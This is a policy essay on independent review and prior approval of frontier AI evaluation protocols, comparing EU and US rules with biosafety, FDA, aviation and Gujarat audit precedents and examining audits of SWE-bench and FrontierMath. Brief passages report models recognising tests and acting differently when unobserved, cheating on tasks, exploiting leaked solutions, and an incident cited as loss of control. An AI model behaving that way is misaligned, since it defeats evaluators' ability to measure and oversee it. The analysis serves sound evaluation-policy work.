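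When developers use the same outside specialist, one mistake can spread across the industry, as happened when Irregular tested models for three competing developers. Time pressure probably makes mistakes more likely. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a release and usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver.

Outsiders also don't know exactly how much went wrong. Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents, each in a different scenario. Irregular may be referring only to the clash of names, which its account focuses on. The Record notes that the company has not said how many incidents there were in total.

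Outside experts have mostly come in after an evaluation has run. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI to understand why its agents had behaved as they did. AISI and Anthropic also planned reviews by METR. Such reviews can improve the next protocol, and embedded evaluators might notice warning signs sooner. But approving a sandbox in advance requires a security engineer as well as an expert on model behaviour. They would also need guidance beyond the International Network's guide, which leaves sandbox configuration to other documents.

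Responsibility for the damage is just as unsettled. The Record lists legal liability and standards of disclosure among the open questions. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cites the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested this allegation. A protocol can at least name the person who must verify the isolation, so that a developer and its contractor don't each assume the other has done it.

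### The biosafety comparison

Biology has long had a procedure for approving experiments that could harm people outside the laboratory. Under guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health, an institutional biosafety committee must approve the riskier kinds of genetic engineering before work begins. The committee reviews the containment, the facilities and the staff's training. At least two members must have no other connection with the institution, and members may not take part in approving their own projects. Less risky experiments need only a notification or are exempt.

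AI evaluators could grade their tests in the same way. A biology quiz would need no containment approval, while an agent with internet access and no safeguards would need a full review. To keep to a two- or three-day schedule, the committee could approve a test environment well in advance, and an engineer could recheck its connections and targets just before each run.

The comparison with biosafety review is weakest for new models. A biosafety committee usually knows a good deal about an organism before choosing the containment, but evaluators test a model because they don't yet know what it can do. They should therefore build the sandbox to contain a more capable model than they expect.

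## What do laws and public commitments require?

American biosafety guidelines require a committee to approve risky experiments before they start. None of the main laws and public commitments on frontier AI in the EU and the United States requires similar approval for an evaluation protocol. Several do provide for outsiders to test a model or audit the company that built it.

A test of a model and an audit of its developer can lead to opposite conclusions about the same release. In the invented network test, an outside tester might build new networks, watch the model break into most of them, and conclude that the developer's claim was wrong. A compliance auditor would check whether the developer had run the promised test, kept the logs and shown the score to its committee. The developer did all three, so it would pass. The auditor would not ask whether the password success should count unless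 the company's own rules covered that question.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI (GPAI) models since August 2025. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing the Code is optional, because developers can show that they comply in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

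The Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with large-scale risks from the most capable models. It names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations of these risks to have three qualities:

- Internal validity: the result is as accurate as possible within the test setting. Developers can support this with enough runs, close reading of the logs, and checks that no test data got into training.
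- External validity: the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers can document how the test environment differs from the real world.
- Reproducibility: the same data, code and conditions produce consistent results.

The forgotten password in the network test is a problem of internal validity. If real office networks are easier to attack than the simulated ones, the test lacks external validity. If a second team would count three solved networks where the first counted two, the result is not reproducible.

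Appendix 3 also requires developers to elicit a model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and to test it with the tools customers are likely to have. A developer would struggle to justify a tiny token budget under that rule. But before the test is run, the developer itself judges whether its protocol meets these requirements.

Signatories must also have independent outside evaluators test the model before release, and must give them adequate access, information and time. Appendix 3 gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests. This is not a strict minimum, but a signatory would struggle to defend the four days that SecureBio got for GPT-6 Astra. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission, which helps keep the test questions out of the signatories' training data.

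External evaluators run their own tests in addition to the developer's. They may receive the developer's test sets and past results where appropriate, but Appendix 3 includes no step for them to approve the developer's protocol.

A signatory can do without outside evaluators in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already completed the Code's risk assessment or was on the market before the Code. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk.
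- The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

New frontier models will rarely qualify for the safe-model exception because they usually score higher than their predecessors. The exception is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, but it depends on the developer's own tests. A model with unchanged benchmark scores could be more likely to deceive its users without the developer knowing. The exception for a failed search for evaluators is reasonable in a field with so few of them, but the developer decides whether the candidates are qualified and how much uncertainty to add.

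The developer also chooses the evaluators. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, though Appendix 3 does not say who pays them. A small nonprofit that got most of its income from the developer's fees would fail this condition, but a firm as large as Accenture might meet it even if it received the same fees.

The Code gives outsiders stronger publication rights after release. Signatories must offer some evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, and may not retaliate against good-faith research. They must normally allow publication within 30 business days. SecureBio has no such right in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

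When an evaluator finds a serious danger, the signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. The signatory writes and applies the criteria for this decision itself, so the Commission is the main outside check.

Signatories send the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, including its risk thresholds. They must finalize the framework at least two weeks before release and send it within five business days of finalizing it. The AI Office could therefore have only about one working week to read the thresholds before the model is released. It also receives a report on each model before release and can ask for a detailed description of the evaluations.

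Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. With access to a model, its staff could check a doubtful result themselves. But the Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve a protocol, so an official who disliked a test would probably object only after the developer had run it.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Of the three US states with frontier AI safety laws (California, Illinois and New York), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

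From 2028 these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they have complied with the law. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the job. That probably includes evaluation protocols, though the company can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test a model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers must also state, at or before each release, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing the risks. A developer that used no third-party evaluators could meet this requirement by saying so.

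The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, but the payment can't depend on the results. Neither can have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire as its auditor, but OpenAI could, because neither the law nor AEF-1 rules out an auditor partly owned by a competitor.

After a critical audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which it also sends to the state. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not make a release depend on the audit, and a yearly audit could happen months after customers receive the model.

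However, the law could make a voluntary promise of sign-off enforceable. If a developer wrote into its framework that a named outsider must approve each protocol before the test, skipping that approval would violate the law. The developer could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither this law nor New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit.

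Two more California laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, regulate the reviewers. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which the state will recognise as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers are not required to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also describes the scheme as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

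SB 813 involves a kind of advance review. Organisations that apply for recognition have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, and a state agency decides whether they qualify. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It would judge an organisation's general methods, not its protocol for a particular model, and it would not review the developer's own protocol.

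A developer that expects lawsuits might still pay for a voluntary audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. The auditing organisation may charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on its findings. SB 813 sets no penalty for a developer that gets a bad report.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 has the same definition, a laboratory that only measures what a model can do would not have to register.

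The register comes with rules on independence. An auditor can't seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit, which would have prohibited one METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic if that assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. The summary of the enacted version mentions only the ban during the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job with the company the day after finishing a favourable report, unless the law's general ban on compromising relationships prevented it.

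### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump. NPR reports that the companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

The "or" would let a company hire an accounting firm to review its procedures and never let an outsider test a model. NPR mentions no minimum time for the work and no right to see a protocol. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but would not break the law. In the narrower field of cyber capabilities, Executive Order 14409 also relies on developers to volunteer their unreleased models.

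### Does any law require outside evaluation?

No US law requires third-party testing of models. In the EU, a developer can comply with the AI Act without signing the Code, but a developer that signs commits to outside testing, with two exceptions. NPR reported at the time of the accord that no law mandates third-party evaluation and that the AI Act only recommends it, which slightly oversimplifies the EU's position on model testing.

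The statement also needs qualifying for audits, because Illinois had already passed a law that will require outsiders to examine a company's compliance from 2028. Those outsiders may never run the model.

| Instrument | Must an outsider take part, and when? | Does the outsider see or approve the protocol? | Who chooses and pays? | What follows from an adverse finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories, before release, with two exceptions | May see test sets and past results; no approval | The developer chooses; Appendix 3 leaves payment open | The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable; the Commission can order a recall |
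| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, as a yearly auditor from 2028 | Can probably see it; no approval | The developer chooses and may pay | Publication, and civil penalties for violations |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No independent audit | No audit at which to see it | No audit to pay for | No audit finding to act on |
| California SB 813 | No | The state reviews an organisation's general methods | The developer may hire and pay one | No penalty for the developer |
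| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No approval | No duty to hire an auditor | An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration |
| White House Accord | Yes, by voluntary promise; NPR mentions no stage | NPR mentions neither | NPR does not specify | No legal penalty |

More rules may follow. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". It also mentions a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent independent audits.

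### The case for a mandate

Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that changing the balance of power between companies and evaluators will take laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If a developer needed a completed evaluation before release, an evaluator could delay the release by refusing a test limited to four days.

The law would have to set minimum terms for evaluations. If it required only "an evaluation", a developer could choose whichever organisation accepted the shortest deadline. The EU Code is a possible model for these terms, since it covers access, information, computing budgets and time.

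A mandate could also help developers that want to be careful. A company that voluntarily gives evaluators 20 business days instead of four adds more than three weeks of testing, and may release its model that much later than a rival. If the same rule applied to both, neither would fall behind the other by giving evaluators enough time.

Supporters of California's register also compare it to financial auditing. In a hearing described by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition argued that business would not work without audited financial statements. The comparison suits company audits better than model tests, because accountants have agreed on rules for what counts as revenue, while evaluators still disagree about whether a model that cheats has completed a task.

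### The case against a mandate

A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar point against a draft of AB 1405, calling the bill premature because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors. The representative warned that a register without such standards would "breed distrust". The Chamber speaks for companies that would have to pay for audits, but it is right that the standards are lacking. For instance, a law that required "best practice" in agentic or safeguard tests would have little agreed practice to refer to.

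Evaluators are also scarce. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom has campaigned for independent verification organisations, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, added that people with enough expertise have probably met the companies' staff during their careers. Strict rules on independence would therefore worsen the shortage.

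A mandate limited to major new models looks feasible, but one that included every minor update would soon overwhelm the field. For a rough estimate, suppose ten companies each release four major models a year, and each model needs a separate 20-day evaluation for each of the Code's four risks. That makes 160 evaluations. A team working 230 days a year could do 11 of them, so 15 teams could cover the work. The real number would be higher, because releases cluster and a biology team can't test for deception.

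Box-ticking is harder to avoid, and the Illinois law could encourage it. A developer that promises outsiders 20 days in its framework risks a penalty if it gives them four, but it would risk much less if it had promised only "appropriate time". Companies therefore have a reason to make vague promises, and auditors will then find that they kept them. Legislators could prevent this by writing the minimum terms into the law, but those terms would become outdated faster than a company's own policy.

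A mandate could also give official weight to tests that have stopped working. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they think nobody is watching. If he is right, a legally required pass could reassure the public more than the evidence justifies. This is a reason for the law to let evaluators report an inconclusive result and to stop developers from treating it as a pass.

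Delay is the drawback developers would notice first. A testing period of twenty business days lasts four weeks, and customers could spend that time using a model with a security flaw that the new model fixes. Developers could recover much of that time by giving evaluators an early checkpoint, and a law could let developers release urgent safety fixes first and have them fully evaluated afterwards.

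## What has prior approval of test plans achieved in other fields?

Researchers in medicine and psychology have been committing to their plans before seeing results for much longer than AI evaluators have. But the best causal evidence on independent checking comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in India, in which economists assigned a reform at random. Studies of medicine and psychology compare periods or groups that also differ in other ways, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to the advance plan.

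### Registration of large heart trials

To register a trial, researchers enter its design and planned outcomes in a public database, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, before they have results. They have to name a primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge the treatment, but nobody has to approve the plan.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements against cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

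The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 39–73% for the earlier trials and 2–25% for the later ones.

Registration could have this effect by leaving researchers fewer choices after they see the data, and so less chance to pick a favourable result from several defensible ones. The later trials contain some evidence for this. In 12 of the 25, the treatment had a significant positive effect on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, almost half of these trials might have counted as successes.

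But this is still a before-and-after comparison, and registration coincides exactly with the later period. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so they could rule out one rival explanation, that later trials compared new treatments with better existing ones. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for new treatments to add. The institute had also become much more involved in designing and running the trials.

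The types of outcomes measured also changed. In their list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured intermediate signs of disease, such as blood pressure or narrowed arteries, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This can't account for the whole decline, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

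Very large trials also normally have a success rate well below half. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

AI developers could easily adopt this kind of advance commitment. Registering a plan need not take long, because they can reuse most of it when a model changes. Unlike in medicine, a public registry would carry the risk that the plan ends up in a model's training data and helps the model recognise the test. Developers could avoid this by giving a dated, confidential copy to someone outside the company and publishing it after the test.

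The bigger difference is which result the tester wants. A drug company wants to find an effect, so a trial with too few patients usually hurts its case. An AI developer testing for a dangerous capability usually hopes to find nothing, and a weak test makes that more likely. If a test has only a 30% chance of detecting a dangerous capability, a developer that registers the test and follows it exactly will still clear 70% of the models that have the capability. Even with registration, somebody would still have to judge whether the test was strong enough.

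### Peer review before the results

Psychology journals judge some study plans in advance, in a process close to joint sign-off. For a registered report, reviewers read the introduction and methods before the researchers collect data, and can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The researchers consider it plausible that registered reports reduce false positives, the selective publication of successes, or both.

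The difference is very large, but researchers chose which format to use. They may prefer registered reports for testing hypotheses they doubt or replicating findings they distrust. A lower share of positive results is also only indirect evidence of accuracy, since it doesn't establish which findings are true.

Registration without prior review has achieved less in psychology. Positive results were no less common in 193 registered studies that were not registered reports than in 193 related studies without registration. The registered studies typically had larger samples, and their researchers more often calculated how many participants they needed. Writing down a plan may therefore have improved the design without making positive results rarer. This fits the idea that prior review matters, although the two comparisons counted positive results differently.

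Registered reports could work through two mechanisms, but only one carries over well to AI. In that one, reviewers can correct a design while it is still easy to change, which would be just as useful for a model that changes every few weeks.

Prior approval also works by changing incentives. Psychologists whose plans have been accepted no longer need a positive result to get published. An AI developer could promise to publish its test results whatever they were, but it would still want the model to pass, because the decision to release the model should depend on those results.

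### Agreement with the US drug regulator

A company that plans to seek approval for a drug from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can first ask the agency to agree to its trial design. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) explains the procedure. Before the trial begins, the company submits a complete protocol, including the planned statistical analysis, usually after meeting with officials to discuss the design. The FDA aims to respond within 45 days. The procedure is voluntary, and a company that fails to get an agreement may still run the trial.

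An agreement covers the critical parts of the design: which patients can take part, the dose, the outcomes and the analysis. The FDA does not endorse every detail. It also does not promise to approve the drug, even if the company follows the protocol exactly, because it has to judge the whole application.

Once the trial has begun, the FDA can change its position on the agreed elements in only two circumstances:

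- The company agrees to the change in writing.
- The FDA identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. Examples include a new safety concern, evidence that the agreed outcome means little for patients, and false or missing information in the company's submission.

If the company makes a substantive change without the FDA's consent, for instance to the main outcome or the patient population, the agreement no longer binds the FDA, though officials will still review the results. Editorial changes and minor adjustments to how the trial runs normally leave the agreement binding.

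Before the FDA rescinds an agreement, it has to give the company its reasons in writing and offer a meeting. It may also consult outside experts, and the company can appeal. According to Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail*, the FDA withdrew its agreement on the drug company Amarin's ANCHOR study because it no longer accepted a drop in triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, as a sign of lower cardiovascular risk. The triglyceride measurements themselves could still be accurate.

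The FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 agreements on trial plans between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1% of them. The FDA attributes this low rate to its careful reviews. The rate is good evidence that companies can rely on an agreement, but it does not establish that the agreements made trials better. That would require comparing similar trials with and without an agreement, and the FDA's guidance contains no such comparison.

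Review again works by correcting the design early, and much of the procedure would suit AI, but the schedule would not. Forty-five days is short for a large drug trial but very long compared with the four business days SecureBio had for GPT-6 Astra, so most of the review would have to take place before the model was ready.

AI agreements would also become outdated much more often. A new model might recognise that a scenario is artificial when its predecessor had treated it as real, or solve every task in a test that used to be difficult. Either would be a "substantial scientific issue" in the FDA's sense and a reason for the agreement to lapse.

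The FDA's agreement to a test plan is valuable to a drug company because the FDA later decides whether to approve the drug. A company that accepts the FDA's demands gains some protection against the agency changing its position later. An outside AI evaluator usually has no say over whether a model is released, so it has much less to offer a developer in return for accepting a stricter test.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

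A regulator that can refuse approval can still sign off on something it does not understand. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a new design on its behalf, certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS acted on faulty readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

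Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The US transportation department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing this change to the FAA. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Those engineers had therefore judged the risk, and how much work to delegate to Boeing, based on a weaker version of the system.

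The Boeing disaster illustrates two weaknesses that no approval procedure removes by itself. Boeing's employees had to approve work that their employer's schedule depended on, and the FAA relied on Boeing to report changes. One disaster can't establish how often delegated approval fails, or whether the FAA would have caught the problem if it had done all the work itself.

Both weaknesses carry over to AI, and the second would probably be worse. Aircraft designs change over years, whereas a developer may retrain a model, give it new tools or replace its safeguards within weeks. The developer can help an approver notice a changed model by providing a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files do. The fingerprint would not show whether the change mattered, and the developer would still have to report changes to tools and safeguards, which are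 separate from those files.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX depended on Boeing for their jobs. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest, and economists tested a way to reduce it.

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, they chose and paid their own auditors. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, auditors could lose theirs for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had not taken.

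Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of these to a reformed system, which had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
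- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more and the least accurate earned less.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked samples from both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements of the same pollutants.

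Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as being within the legal limit. The reform reduced such false reports by about 80%. The readings for particulate matter, an important air pollutant, suggest how the auditors had been cheating. Many had reported a level just below the limit, where it would pass without looking suspiciously good:

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | Independent readings in the same range |
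|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed group, so the improvement can't simply be due to more honest firms joining the reform.

The plants also changed their behaviour. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. This result is less robust than the one on honest reporting, because a few very dirty plants contributed a lot to it. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

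The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. Accurate audits gave plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They have weaker evidence on accuracy pay. Auditors at reformed plants began reporting noticeably higher pollution just when this pay began. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, rechecks would give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

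None of the reform's four parts was prior approval of a test plan. Auditors in both groups measured pollution with the same standardised methods. The reform changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. The experiment is strong causal evidence for giving auditors better incentives, at least in Gujarat, but it does not show whether approving a protocol improves a test.

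The change in incentives could carry over to AI if a common fund paid evaluators and assigned them to developers. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk, whereas 42 audit firms took part in the first year in Gujarat. Even a random choice among three evaluators would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one. Outsiders could also rerun a random fifth of an evaluation, as long as the developer kept the exact version of the model that was tested, even after releasing a newer one.

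Such rechecks would be better at catching false reports than bad tests, because rerunning an AI test repeats any flaw in its design, whereas the colleges in Gujarat could measure the pollution directly. Surprise would also help less than it did in Gujarat, where plants could run their pollution controls for a scheduled audit but could not prepare for an unannounced recheck. An AI model may recognise a test from its content, even if the developer has not been told about it.

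A reform can also take longer to introduce than to test. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment, the regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not put them into practice until January 2015. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. They also face a weaker threat than the plants did. The regulator in Gujarat could have a plant's electricity cut off, while most AI evaluators can at most publish their findings.

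## Does outside review improve evaluations and change what developers do?

The evidence from AI is less conclusive than the Gujarat experiment because it comes from looking back at what evaluators and companies happened to do. Audits of three well-known benchmarks provide the most detailed evidence on whether review makes tests more accurate. Experts had checked the tasks in two of the benchmarks before developers relied on the scores.

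### What the screening of SWE-bench Verified missed

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. The model gets a description of a fault and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. Its repair must pass hidden tests from the original project. Many tasks in the first version, from 2023, had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct repairs. In 2024, OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three independently reviewing each, and kept 500.

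Few evaluation protocols are likely to get such a thorough check, and it still missed a lot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

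- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the code that a correct repair did not need.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A model could repair the software correctly and still fail because it chose a different name.

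OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, and faulty tests make tasks difficult, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, so at least that share of the benchmark was faulty. If a model could solve those tasks only with inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 85%, no model, however capable, could have reached that threshold without inside knowledge.

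Some models did have prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them referred to a later version of the software that contained the answer. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI also questioned models from three companies, including its own, and found that all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks.

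The later reviewers had an advantage because they could start from the tasks that a strong model kept failing. OpenAI had not yet released o3 when the engineers screened the tasks in 2024. An approver who reads only the plan and the tasks is in much the same position as those engineers. A trial run with a strong model, followed by a close reading of its failures, would make approval more informative.

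The 2024 screening probably improved the benchmark, and OpenAI calls the result a big improvement on the original. But the audit doesn't show how much the screening helped, because the auditors did not apply the same method to the tasks OpenAI had removed.

OpenAI audited the benchmark because progress on it had slowed, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. A developer has a commercial reason to find flaws that lower its coding scores, but not flaws that lower its scores for dangerous capabilities. This is a good argument for having outsiders look for flaws in dangerous-capability tests, although the audit involved no outside approval.

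### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would also use the benchmark, on its public dashboard, partly to inform discussions of AI safety.

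OpenAI then audited the tasks themselves and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this group judged 249 broken.

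The two counts differ by 49 tasks, nearly 7% of the benchmark, so careful reviewers can disagree enough to change whether a model crosses a threshold. More faults may remain in the 445 tasks that passed the filter, which neither group examined.

The faults did not always lower scores. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken ones. Using the agents' count, the minimum is 56. Some tests check too little, so they accept incomplete repairs. Models may also have guessed or remembered details that the descriptions left out.

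The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside company that ranks models, had already found another problem with SWE-bench Pro and dropped it because some models were copying solutions from the projects' edit histories. OpenAI's earlier recommendation was similar to a sign-off and rested on a check for one kind of fault. Anyone who approves a test should therefore state which faults they looked for.

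FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a similar history. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to some of them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that, after people checked the flags, 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The error rate was slightly lower among the hardest problems, with errors in 19 of 50.

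According to the history of the benchmark on systems-analysis.ru, Epoch had completed the main collection in February 2025, more than 15 months before it published the corrections. The website backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch's conclusion that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Earlier comparisons between models were therefore mostly right, but comparisons of a model's score with a fixed threshold could have been wrong because the corrections raised the scores.

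| Benchmark | Check before use | Who found the faults | Use before the audit | Tasks with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Three engineers per task | OpenAI and engineers working with it | About 18 months | At least 82 of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI checked for contamination before recommending it | Artificial Analysis found copying; OpenAI found broken tasks | Developers and CAIS had adopted it | 200 or 249 of 731, depending on the reviewers |
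| FrontierMath | Expert mathematicians vetted the problems | Epoch AI | More than 15 months for the main collection | 147 of 350 |

These audits are better evidence for repeated checking than for outside approval. Epoch found faults in its own benchmark, and OpenAI audited benchmarks that it uses heavily. OpenAI says benchmark results inform its deployment and safety decisions, but it does not identify a release that a broken task affected.

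Reviewers can now find faults more easily because AI models can read through thousands of failed attempts, which OpenAI says was impractical until recently. An approver could use the same method before the scored run, but people would still have to check the results, because OpenAI's engineers found more broken tasks than its agents did.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning as well as its models. Five days after METR published its criticisms of the company's August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing makes it plausible that METR influenced the decision. However, Anthropic based the announcement on future models. It moved towards METR's view of where Anthropic's research was heading, but did not conclude that its newest released model had met the threshold.

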